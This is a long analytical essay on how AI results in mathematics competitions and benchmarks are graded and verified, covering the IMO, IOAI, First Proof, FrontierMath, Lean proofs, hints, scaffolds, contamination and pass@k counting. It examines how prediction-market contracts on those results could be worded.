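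The complaint arose from a dinner just after the closing ceremony, where employees of an AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. Another coordinator objected that this was nothing like the discussions with team leaders and colleagues that settle a student's mark, and noted that no formal agreement governed how AI systems took part.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to Google. The essay doesn't name a company, and a coordinator at a party could not have supplied the president's public confirmation. That confirmation is good evidence that the IMO's leadership endorsed the 35-point score, but weaker evidence that Google's proofs went through every step that a student's script does. So a contract that required "a score confirmed by the IMO" would have been easy to resolve as yes, while one that required "grading under the same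 procedure as contestants" would have been open to dispute.

The essay proposes that an arbiter outside the AI companies publish and enforce the test conditions. It also recommends a post by the mathematician Terence Tao that raises similar objections.

### Marking without the scheme

OpenAI's medallists knew what an IMO proof should look like, but Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, argued that outsiders cannot be sure their marks would match the IMO's because they do not have its marking scheme.

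Even the people who write the marking scheme find it hard to anticipate what students will submit. On problem 3 in 2025, vEnhance and the other coordinators argued for a long time about a deduction that he thinks they never had to make. They then met cases they had not prepared for, such as a student whose final constant was too low because of a small, fixable slip. He read about a hundred scripts for that problem, so a ruling on one could carry over to the others. Three medallists grading five proofs from a single system have neither the marking scheme nor the other scripts.

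None of this matters much for a proof that is plainly complete. Several mathematically trained readers read some of the published proofs and thought they deserved full marks, though they found OpenAI's oddly worded and repetitive. But OpenAI had no points to spare. If each of its five proofs had a 3% chance of losing at least one point from the official markers, the chance of keeping all 35 would have been 0.97⁵, or 86%. At 10% per proof, it would have been 0.9⁵, or 59%.

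A perfect score in 2026 was much safer, because the gold cut-off was 29. Suppose each of the six proofs had a 10% chance of being worth nothing, a far harsher assumption than losing a point. One worthless proof would leave 35 points, still gold, and two would leave 28, one point short. The chance of at most one worthless proof, and therefore of gold, is 0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 89%. Whether a market can rely on outside graders therefore depends heavily on the gap between the score and the cut-off, which nobody knows when the contract opens.

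### Official marking in 2026

The IMO's organisers marked AI proofs again in 2026, including perfect papers from Huawei's Celia and from dots-note-3.0, made by the social media company Xiaohongshu. Only seven students got perfect scores. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to return their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human intervention.

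Releasing the problems late prevents leaks before the students' exam. It also means that the AI attempts took place after hundreds of people had left the exam room knowing solutions. A short time limit reduces the risk that one of those solutions reaches a company, but the report does not give the limit's length. Without that figure, readers also cannot tell whether the attempts met a contract requiring the same time limit as the contestants had.

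The Chinese news report *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金 创新解法惊艳全场* (2026) describes dots-note-3.0's result as the first official IMO gold certification for a Chinese model and the second in the world, after Google's. It says the model worked in ordinary language from reading the problems to writing the proofs. It also quotes two gold medallists from China's national Olympiad praising the solutions' elegance, though their praise did not affect the marks.

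Xiaohongshu entered the contest with a branch of its model and an internal scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code that direct a model during an attempt (van Weelie, 2026, *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*). The scaffold had the model generate proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. At the time of the contest, the company promised to open-source dots-note-3.0 "in the near future" (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). On August 14 it released dots3-note Preview, which uses neither the same branch nor the same scaffold. Van Weelie warns that reports crediting the released model with 42 points overstate what the public received. Anyone settling a contract on whether an open-source model won gold would have to distinguish the released model from the system that competed.

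The IMO's general regulations and its annual regulations for 2026 contain no clause on AI entries. The closest rule lets deputy leaders and some observers ask to sit the exam under conditions that the host country sets, but they do not count as participants. The time limit and the ban on human help in 2026 are known from press reports and Xiaohongshu's own account. A contract that requires an attempt "under the IMO's rules for AI" would therefore refer to rules that are not in the regulations.

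### An Olympiad with written rules for AI

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), where school students solve machine-learning tasks, wrote rules for entering AI models. In 2026 it added an AI Models Track, separate from the student contest in Astana. An organisation could enter up to three models, only one of which could be internal. The first model was free and each additional one cost €25,000, but sponsors could enter two for free.

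Each organisation runs its own model, as at the IMO, but the rules spell out what it may do:

- The organisers release three tasks on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, at the start of each of the two student rounds. The model then has six hours.
- It may make up to 50 submissions per task, and Kaggle scores every entry in the same fixed environment.
- People may start the run, watch the output and restart services that fail. They may not solve, correct, debug or edit anything, and the model must submit its own answers.
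- The organisation must declare any internet access, code execution, search tools, multiple agents, private tools and human-written prompts. It is also expected to publish the time, cost and number of tokens used.
- The model must write a short technical report on each task within 30 minutes of the end of the day's competition.

The organisers still can't see whether an engineer intervened during an attempt, so they give awards only to publicly accessible models whose results the Jury can reproduce. An internal model gets a percentile for reference but no award. Each organisation may nominate a representative to the track's Jury. The Jury can raise questions and propose decisions, but only the IOAI's own committee and Board can make binding decisions.

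These rules would cause problems for a carelessly written contract, such as "Will an AI win gold at IOAI 2026?" The track ranks the models against each other, with scores normalised to the best AI result on each task. A model could therefore win gold by doing well compared with the other entries, even if they all did worse than the students. The strongest system in the contest could also fail to win gold because it was private.

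A contract on a particular score would also be hard to resolve for a private model, since the organisers publish only percentiles for private models, not individual scores. A contract that required a "certified" result would conflict with the disclaimer that a ranking is not a certification of any model. Competition ended on August 6, but the organisers allowed three weeks for further submissions from August 10 and then up to a week each for the report, the Jury and the Board. If every stage took its full time, the awards would come around September 21, too late for a market that closed at the end of August. The IOAI also reserved the right to update the rules before the event, though not to change the format substantially.

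### When outsiders run the model

Because the Jury insists on reproducing results, its process has some of the advantages of a third-party attempt. People outside the company can choose the prompts, watch the whole run and publish it, and they have less reason to make the model look good. But they can only test models they have access to, and in July 2025 they didn't have access to either gold-level model.

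A poor third-party result is also weaker evidence about a model than a good one. MathArena's judges wrote their own marking schemes for the 2025 problems, and the best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 13 out of 42 points. That was its score under MathArena's procedure, but another procedure could do better, as the researchers who used hints and repeated sampling found.

By 2026 outsiders were reporting perfect scores. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), published by the coding-assistant company Cline, describes a test in which graders saw each proof without the model's name and had a rubric and reference solutions, some in Lean. The testers told the models not to use the internet, gave them only a tool for submitting solutions, and checked the logs afterwards for browsing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect 42 points. The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores from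 four attempts of his own.

Hiding the names is better than asking three people to mark a proof they know is OpenAI's. The graders still have no official marking scheme, but that hardly matters here because a perfect score is 13 points above the gold cut-off. More seriously, Cline both ran the test and organised the grading, so a market that used the test as a resolution source would be trusting one company with both jobs.

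### First Proof, before and after it had rules

First Proof is a project by research mathematicians to test AI on problems from their own work. It has used two quite different procedures within four months. For the first round, in February 2026, the organisers collected ten lemmas, which are results proved on the way to a larger theorem. Their authors had proved them but not published the proofs. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the organisers posted the problems online and gave companies and the public a week to attempt them.

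Anyone could take part in First Proof. The rules did not allow human mathematical input, but nobody checked how submissions were produced, and the organisers had no means of enforcing the rules. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems. The company first thought six of its attempts were probably correct, then withdrew its claim for problem 2 after outside mathematicians had examined the proof. Howlett (2026) concluded in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that AI was not about to replace mathematicians, and reported that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked. Kolda, a member of the First Proof team, quotes the remark about these dialogues in the introduction to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*.

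A market on "how many First Proof problems will AI solve?" would have been nearly impossible to settle from that round. The organisers did not grade the solutions, so the count depended on online discussion among mathematicians, and a claimed solution that looked right in the first week could turn out to be wrong in the second.

The organisers ran every system themselves in the second round, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each entry had to be code that called publicly available models, took in the ten problems and returned its solutions within 24 hours with no further interaction. The organisers copied the code to a fresh rented computer, ran it, collected the logs and shut the machine down. They consider the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed". OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams entered three scaffolds, one from ETH Zurich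 and Aarhus University, one from UCLA and one from Princeton.

The requirement for public models excluded the companies' internal systems, which had done far better than their public ones in February, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The choice of problems also lowered scores. Before the test, the authors tried their problems on several leading models through a service that kept no data, and those models solved none of the ten that made the final set. They could not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because the service did not offer it. The results therefore show how public systems perform on problems that slightly weaker public systems had failed.

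The project paid thirty specialists to grade the 39 solutions. (The ETH–Aarhus system had no answer to problem 6 because of a technical fault.) The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees. As at a mathematics journal, the referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A grade of "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions" counted as a pass.

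For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which is in metric geometry. Scientific American credited the ETH–Aarhus system with "six or seven" problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four to five, while Nature credited the ETH–Aarhus team with six.

These ranges come from proofs near the line between minor and major revisions. When some referees asked where that line was, the organisers told them that a mathematical error or gap needed only a minor revision if a specialist could repair it so surely that nobody would have to review the repair. Two referees can agree about what is wrong with a proof and still disagree about whether the revision is minor, because they may not be equally confident in somebody else's repair. The project's editorial board turned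 the grades into a single verdict for each solution. The Harvard FAS account of the round includes a chart of every referee's grade.

The board's rules were strict only about mathematics. A correct, comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its citations. Several solutions to problem 2 followed an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it, in places line by line and with the same labels. Abouzaid and colleagues say a human who submitted such a solution would have been flagged for plagiarism, but it could still pass under the board's rules.

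A contract on whether "AI solves at least seven" of these ten problems resolves yes if it counts every system's solutions together. If it requires one system to solve all seven, the result depends on a borderline proof, so the contract needs to name the editorial board's verdict as final. Requiring proofs to be "essentially flawless" could only lower the counts. The organisers had done nearly everything one could ask of an official test, but the contract's writer would still have had to choose between these readings in advance.

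### Proofs that a computer checks

Checking proofs by computer can remove borderline grades. Each step of a Lean proof must follow from definitions, earlier results or accepted rules of logic, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel accepts or rejects the whole proof, so graders don't need a marking scheme or have to negotiate a score.

AxiomProver, a system built by the American startup Axiom Math, produces proofs of this kind. In December 2025 it attempted the Putnam, a 12-problem contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Axiom reported that it had solved eight problems by the end of the exam and the remaining four in the following days. Anyone can check these proofs by running the files through Lean, without trusting Axiom or finding three medallists to grade them.

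Lean certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the original problem, and the two can easily differ. Suppose a problem asks for all pairs of positive integers with a − b = 0. The answer is every pair in which a equals b. But if the translator uses Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 also equals 0. The formal problem then has extra solutions, and even a correct proof of it doesn't solve the original problem.

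Other mismatches are less technical. If a translator accidentally adds two conditions that contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the kernel will accept a very short proof of a hard theorem. If the problem says "find all n with this property", a system might answer "the set of all n with this property", which is formally correct but would earn no points at an Olympiad. A checker should also look for additional assumptions, because Lean allows an author to declare a statement true without proving it. Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on.

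The same division of labour applies to research. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a Lean proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that readers of such a proof need to trust Lean's kernel instead of the model, but that a person must still read the formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters. This is far less work than marking a long proof, and several people can do it independently. For a market, it would be best if someone other than the developer published the formal statements before the attempt, so that nobody has to argue about them afterwards.

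A Lean file doesn't show who wrote the proof or how. The kernel would accept the proof even if a mathematician had supplied the key idea or the system had worked for a week. Computer checking therefore replaces the coordinators, who grade the proofs, but not the invigilators, who make sure contestants follow the exam rules.

### Two scores for o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over an AI mathematics score arose even though the grading was automatic. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard problems assembled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, and a program checks whether the model's answer matches it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored just over 25%. No earlier model had scored more than about 2%. After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025,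 Epoch ran the test itself and got about 10%.

Nobody disputed how any individual answer was marked. Epoch suggested that the scores might differ because OpenAI had used a stronger internal scaffold or more computing power, or because the two tests may have used different sets of problems, with 180 in the older version of the benchmark and 290 in the newer one. OpenAI said it had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, confirmed that the public model was different. OpenAI's December chart had also shown a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing power, but the headlines used the higher one.

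The change of problems cannot explain the whole gap if the newer set included all the older problems. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the same system had failed all 110 new problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%. Epoch's 10% is only 29 correct answers. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the scaffold, the computing power or luck.

OpenAI had also paid for the creation of FrontierMath and could see most of its problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this publicly only around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and solutions. The other differences could account for the gap between the two scores, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders had no way to check whether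 it had.

Epoch now runs its own tests of released models on FrontierMath and publishes the results. It also keeps a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI does not have. If a model did much better on the other problems than on equally hard ones in this set, that would suggest that the answers had leaked into its training. A contract on whether "an AI scores 25% on FrontierMath by the end of 2024" would have resolved yes if it relied on OpenAI's announcement, but no if it relied on Epoch's own test of a released model.

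## Time, help and training data

Conditions such as the scaffold and the computing power may explain much of the gap between o3's two FrontierMath scores. In July 2025 Terence Tao explained how much such conditions would matter for human contestants. He imagined an IMO team leader changing the exam's format for the team's six students and listed seven ways to do so, each of which has a counterpart for an AI.

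| Change for the students | Counterpart for an AI | What a criterion can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Several days for each question | A run that lasts for days, or one that thousands of chips share | Hours, and perhaps cost |
| The leader rewrites the questions in an easier format | People translate the problems into a formal language | Whose translation counts, if any |
| Calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks, internet | Code, Lean, web search | A list of permitted tools |
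| The six students work together | Many copies of a model share partial results | Whether several copies or models count as one system |
| The leader suggests approaches and stops students who are stuck | Hints in the prompt, or an engineer who restarts a run | What people may tell the system, and when |
| The leader submits only the best solution to each question | Best-of-n selection | Number of submissions, and who chooses |
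| The leader withdraws the team silently if nobody does well | A company publishes only its successes | Which attempts the developer must announce beforehand |

Students produce the solutions in all seven formats, but Tao thought that students who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of the others. He was therefore wary of comparing AI systems with each other, or with contestants, unless the test followed a controlled method that the competing teams had not chosen themselves. He also said he would not comment on any self-reported AI result if the company had not disclosed its method before the competition. A similar rule for a market could count only attempts whose conditions the developer had published in advance. This would exclude results announced without prior disclosure, regardless of the quality of the proofs.

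Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and once competed in mathematics contests, accepted these objections but thought they changed little. He argued that almost any high-school student given several days, teammates and some gentle hints would still nearly always score zero on an IMO paper. He excluded proof assistants, internet searches and hints clear enough to earn a point from this claim. He thought the conditions matter mainly for comparing models within a fairly narrow range of ability. He also considered it fair to run many copies of a model at once, because an AI can work that way on real problems too.

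Mowshowitz is probably right about what most people want to learn from an AI's result, but a contract on gold can depend on a small difference in score. In 2024 a score of 28 earned silver and 29 earned gold. Another day or a well-chosen hint can decide the market for a system that close to the cut-off. He also relied on the 2025 systems having no outside tools or internet access, which he considered confirmed, but the confirmation came from the companies.

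### Three days and a translated paper

The attempt that scored 28 points in 2024 included several of the changes on Tao's list. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two programs, AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry problem and AlphaProof for the other five. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, chair of that year's problem selection committee, marked the proofs under the IMO's rules and gave full marks on four problems.

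AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of the three problems it solved. Contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, so three days is 48 times as long. If the cut-off had been 28 that year, a contract based only on the score would have resolved yes, but one that also required the contestants' time limit would have resolved no.

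Experts also translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand as soon as the exam paper came out. Four of these ask the contestant to find something, such as all functions with a certain property, and then prove the answer. Lean can only check a definite claim, so the system needs a candidate answer before it can start on the proof. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, generated hundreds of candidates, including the correct answers to all four problems, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. The translators did not supply any answers. The rule on translation that Christiano posted in July 2025 would probably have allowed this approach.

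The 19 seconds are harder to interpret because they began when AlphaGeometry 2 received the formal version of its problem. In a 2022 comment on Christiano's post, a former IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of another olympiad wrote that a program could very probably solve most IMO geometry problems already. He thought the main difficulty was converting the text into an algebraic statement. If he was right, people had done a good part of the work on the geometry problem before the timing began. A criterion with a time limit should therefore specify whether time runs from the release of the exam paper or from when the system receives its input.

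### What a time limit leaves open

A time limit caps how long a computation lasts, but any number of chips can share the work. That could matter a lot for AlphaProof, which tackles a hard problem by generating many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and training on them until it can prove the original. Hubert and colleagues tested how many past non-geometry IMO problems it could solve with different amounts of computation, measured in TPU time. One TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

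| Average computing power per problem | Past IMO problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

A budget of 50 TPU-days can mean one chip for 50 days or 50 chips for one day. Fitting it into 4.5 hours would take about 270 chips per problem, or 800 for a session of three, if the work divided evenly. The largest budget would take 8,000 chips. AlphaProof's main training used the equivalent of 4,000 chips for 20 days, so Google could presumably have found the 800. The work doesn't divide perfectly, since each round of training builds on the one before, which may be why the 2024 attempt took days. Still, using more chips can help a developer meet a time limit.

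Google's 2025 model, which needed no translators, used "parallel thinking", exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before it answered (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). This resembles Tao's six students sharing their progress, except that the number of students isn't fixed. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* asked whether a combination of several models would count as one AI. The reply was that any AI system counted, and that many already consisted of several smaller ones.

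Parallel work also makes it unclear what "hours" means. In Deedy Das's test on the 2026 problems, systems with full marks reportedly took between 2.5 and 17.4 hours in total, while contestants get nine. The fastest system was within the limit however the hours are counted. The slowest was far over it if it worked on one problem at a time. But a system that works on all three problems of a session at once can spend up to 4.5 hours on each, or 27 hours on all six. The slowest system averaged 2.9 hours per problem, so it might have finished both sessions on time if it worked this way.

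Christiano avoided this ambiguity by setting a single 4.5-hour limit for each day's three problems. A looser phrase such as "within nine hours" would also let a system spend eight hours on the first paper and one on the second, which no contestant can do.

A market could limit computing power by setting a maximum cost. Outsiders can at least check the cost of running a public model. In Cline's test on the 2026 problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points for 12 cents. Claude Fable 5's run cost about 140 times as much, or about $17. A $1 limit would have admitted DeepSeek's run and excluded Fable's.

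A limit in dollars becomes less strict as prices fall. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5's attempts at the 2025 problems cost about $54 each and scored an average of 16 points. A $50 limit chosen in 2025 to exclude such attempts would have allowed both of Cline's runs a year later.

### When Lean is a tool

The condition "no tools" also needs a definition. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, points out that neither OpenAI nor Google used Lean in 2025, and that Lean would have counted as tool use. But the IMO Grand Challenge requires proofs in Lean, and the IMO had offered OpenAI a version of the contest in Lean. If a contract combined "no tools" with the Grand Challenge's format, an AI could satisfy it only by writing Lean proofs without running the checker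 on them.

Reference material causes a similar problem. Luong and Lockhart say they gave their model access to a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. The model may have studied these solutions in training, as students study old papers. It may instead have been able to consult them during the exam, which would be like bringing a book, and contestants may not do that. The announcement's wording fits either case, so if a contract had banned reference material, the resolver would have had to ask Google which was true.

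### Getting five solutions out of an older model

The biggest dispute over help in 2025 concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public before the exam. It scored about 13 points in MathArena's evaluation. Within days, Huang and Yang (2025) reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that the same model had solved five of the six problems. Their scaffold accounted for most of the difference.

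Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens, or fragments of words, to think before it answered. Even a trivial fact could take a few thousand to prove, and the model nearly always ran out before it had finished a problem. Huang and Yang therefore divided the work into steps, each with a fresh allowance:

1. The model writes a number of first attempts, under instructions that stress rigour over reaching an answer.
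2. It reviews each attempt and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now with a marker's instructions, goes through the solution and lists every critical error and every gap in the argument.
4. It checks this list for false alarms.
5. It corrects the solution, which then goes back to step 3.
6. The scaffold accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

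Repeated checks catch errors that the model misses by chance. If it overlooked a particular error 20% of the time, and each check were independent, the error would survive all five checks 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of the time. But the checks are not independent, because the same model writes and marks the proof, and it may have blind spots that repetition will not reveal. Huang and Yang also judged the final proofs themselves, whereas MathArena had two human judges grade each proof without knowing which model had written it.

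For problems 1 and 2, Huang and Yang gave the model a suggested method as well as a scaffold. After the text of problem 1 they added "Let us try to solve the problem by induction." For problem 2 they suggested analytic geometry, which means turning the figure into coordinates and equations. They acknowledged that both suggestions were hints but argued that the hints mainly saved computing power. Induction is a standard method for statements about whole numbers, and a system with many copies of the model would surely have assigned one to try it.

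This defence is better under some criteria than others. A system that used a separate copy to try each of five general methods on every problem would need five times the computing power but no more time. If a contract limits only time, the hint saves computing power, which the contract doesn't limit. Another difficulty is that the person giving the hint has to know which method to name. The solutions were already public when Huang and Yang gave hints on two problems and none on the others.

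Later experiments support them on the main point. Huang and Yang removed the two sentences, changed nothing else in their code, and still got solutions to both problems, though this took more computing power. They also got five solutions each from Grok 4 and GPT-5 without hints.

The best evidence that the scaffold contained no hidden help comes from another contest, the International Mathematics Competition for university students. It took place after Huang and Yang had published their code, so nobody could have written its solutions into the prompts. MathArena ran the code on the contest's problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% on its own, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 contestants. With the scaffold it scored 94.5%, enough for third place. The creator of Manifold's market on accessible models had set a similar challenge, which was to take a prompting method that worked on the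 2025 IMO and use it unchanged on the next IMO.

Google's instructions to its model also included hints, which Luong and Lockhart describe as general tips on how to approach IMO problems. A contract that banned all hints would have excluded Google's 35 points, even though the IMO had confirmed them. A contract that banned only hints people wrote after seeing the problems would have excluded Huang and Yang's first result but allowed Google's, as long as the company had written its tips before the exam.

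### Whether a scaffold is part of the model

The result was awkward for two markets on Manifold. The creator of the market on accessible models dismissed the paper and resolved to no. The other market asked whether an AI model "published prior to the 2025 IMO" would reach gold, and its terms were more favourable to Huang and Yang. It defined "published" as publicly available or described in detail in a public paper, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was publicly available. It also accepted academic papers as evidence, and the first version of their paper came out long before the September 1 deadline.

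A trader on Manifold who admitted having a stake in the outcome gave three reasons for not counting Huang and Yang's result: they had used hints, had not mentioned a time limit, and had not published their scaffold before the exam. The objection about time is weak, because the criteria asked for the contestants' hours *or* "equivalent performance" on the problems after their release, which makes the time limit close to optional. The hints are a better reason, since a performance with hints is arguably not equivalent to a contestant's.

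Whether the objection about the scaffold holds depends on what "model" means. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the condition, but the full system that produced the proofs did not, because its code appeared after the exam. Huang and Yang had been using the checking step since well before the IMO but had not published it, so at least that part would have met a condition that only required the system to exist before the exam.

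The question mattered more than the hints in the long run, because Huang and Yang later managed without hints but could not publish their scaffold retroactively. Another trader said he didn't think the result should count but wasn't sure. The price on Manifold was 12% the day before the IMO opened. It was 5% after the market's closing date of September 2, when the market was still unresolved, so traders evidently expected it to be resolved under the stricter reading.

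### Contamination

A model can also get help before the attempt if its training data contain the problems and their solutions. Some of the clearest evidence of this contamination comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying contest for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which are easy to memorise.

Balunovic and colleagues compared how models scored on the AIME questions of 2024 and 2025. One year's questions may be easier, so the researchers used students' results to correct for this. If students at a certain rank scored 70% in 2025 and 72% in 2024, a model that scored 70% in 2025 should score about 72% on the 2024 questions. Most models beat their expected 2024 scores by 10 to 20 percentage points, or three to six of the year's 30 questions. QwQ-Preview-32B beat its expected score by nearly 60 points.

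The method assumes that if one exam is harder than another for students, it is harder for models by the same amount, which isn't always true. But the researchers found a much smaller gap when they made the same comparison for the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, a less prominent contest whose questions they think are less likely to be in training data. A general mismatch between students and models would not explain this difference between the contests.

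A 15-point gap is large enough to change how a market resolves. A contract on whether an AI scores 80% on AIME 2024 could resolve yes for a model that would solve only 65% of new questions of the same difficulty. IMO proofs are harder to memorise than the AIME's three-digit answers, but the IMO has only six problems, so memorising one could raise a model's score by up to seven points.

IMO contracts usually use one of two safeguards. Christiano required developers to freeze their systems before the exam, while Manifold's stricter market set a one-month deadline for reports.

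Freezing the model keeps that year's solutions out of its training data, but the prompt can still reveal them. Huang and Yang used a model that Google had released before the exam, but the two hints came from people who could have read the solutions. A contract that forbade any change to a model's parameters after the exam began would also be too strict. It would rule out AlphaProof, which trains itself on variants of a problem during the attempt, even though no solution leaks in and no person intervenes.

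Freezing also doesn't help if a new problem resembles an old one. Balunovic and colleagues searched online for the 2025 questions with an AI research tool and found similar versions of eight AIME questions and one from the Harvard–MIT tournament. Most were easy, and the researchers don't think they affected the overall results. At the IMO, though, one familiar problem could raise a score from 28 points to 35.

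A short deadline keeps contest problems out of a model's training data only if companies need longer than that to train on new material. MathArena tests models within a few hours or days of a contest. Balunovic and colleagues concede that a company could in theory update a private model in that time, but they consider the risk minimal because current training methods take much longer. A one-month deadline is less reassuring. It also doesn't stop a model with web search from finding a solution the day after the exam, or an engineer who has read one from rewriting a prompt in minutes. Manifold's stricter market therefore also banned internet access and any earlier exposure to the problems, but nobody outside the company could check whether a private model met those conditions.

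## One run or many

A language model's output is partly random, so a system that proves a theorem on one run may fail on the next, even with the same prompt and the same amount of time. Students sit the IMO once, but a developer can run its system on the same problems many times. A contract on whether "an AI" wins gold leaves unclear which of those runs counts.

### Five ways to count

Suppose a system solves a problem with probability p each time it runs. Different ways of scoring repeated runs can give the same system very different results.

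| Measure | What counts as success | Chance of success | Example with p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run accuracy, or pass@1 | The only run is correct | p | 80% |
| pass@k | At least one of k runs is correct | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 99.8% for four runs |
| pass^k | All k runs are correct | pᵏ | 41% for four runs |
| Majority voting | The most common of n answers is correct | Depends on how far the wrong answers agree | 94% for five runs, if all wrong answers agree |
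| Best-of-n selection | The chosen one of n candidates is correct | s × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) | 90% for four candidates, if s = 0.9 |

In the last formula, s is the chance that the selector picks a correct candidate when there is at least one.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits a programmer who has a set of tests and can generate a hundred versions of a program and keep one that passes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. It requires all k attempts to succeed, because an airline needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

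Majority voting suits problems with short answers. The system solves the problem several times and submits the answer it reached most often. Voting doesn't work for proofs, since two correct proofs rarely have the same text. It can also lower accuracy. If a system is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, a vote among five runs is right only 32% of the time. If the wrong answers all differ, two matching correct answers are enough to win. In MathArena's short-answer contests, Balunovic and colleagues ran each model four times per question and averaged the results instead of voting.

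Best-of-n selection also works for proofs, but it depends on how reliably the selector picks a correct one. With p = 0.8, four candidates almost always include a correct proof, but a system whose selector finds it 80% of the time does no better than a single run.

### The same system at 1% and at 99%

Suppose a system solves each of the first five problems of an IMO paper on 80% of its runs, never solves the sixth, and gets no partial credit. Gold requires five complete solutions, so the system must solve all five in the same run.

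| What the contract counts | Calculation | Chance of gold |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| The best of four whole exams | 1 − (1 − 0.328)⁴ | 80% |
| Four tries per problem, with a perfect selector | (1 − 0.2⁴)⁵ | 99% |
| Gold on all four exams | 0.328⁴ | 1% |

A trader who knew exactly how good the system was would value a yes contract at 33 cents if it counted one run and at 99 cents if it allowed four tries per problem. The phrase "best of four attempts" could mean either the best whole exam or the best solution to each problem. Choosing problem by problem is far more generous, because the system can combine its proof of problem 1 from one run with its proof of problem 2 from another. If the best whole exam counts, a single run has to contain all five proofs.

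A contract could instead require the average of four runs to reach the gold cut-off. This system solves four problems on average, for 28 points, which was a silver-medal score in 2025. If the cut-off is 35, as it was in 2025, every run must score 35, because the system can never score more. The chance of that is 1%. If the cut-off is 29, as in 2024 and 2026, the system needs 17 correct solutions out of a possible 20 across the four runs, and the chance rises to 41%. A single run needs five solutions under either cut-off, so its chance stays at 33%.

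This matters for any market that relies on MathArena, whose IMO scores are averages over four runs. In 2025 GPT-5 averaged 5.3 points out of 7 on problem 4. That average could come from three perfect solutions and one that scored zero, or from four solutions that each lost a point or two. A contract on whether a model "can" solve problem 4 might resolve yes in the first case and no in the second.

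### Estimating the chances from a few runs

Nobody knows p in advance. Evaluators run the system n times on a problem, count the c correct runs, and estimate from those. For pass@k, Chen and colleagues use the formula

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(n, k) possible groups of k runs, and C(n − c, k) of them contain nothing but failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that k runs, picked at random from the n, all fail. For a whole problem set, evaluators average the estimates over the problems.

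Say a system solves a problem on 3 runs out of 10. There are 210 ways to pick four of the ten runs, and 35 of them include only failures, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 35/210, or 83%. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into 1 − (1 − p)⁴ gives 76% instead. Chen and colleagues showed that this second method gives results that are too low on average. It amounts to drawing a run, putting it back and drawing again, so the same failure can come up more than once.

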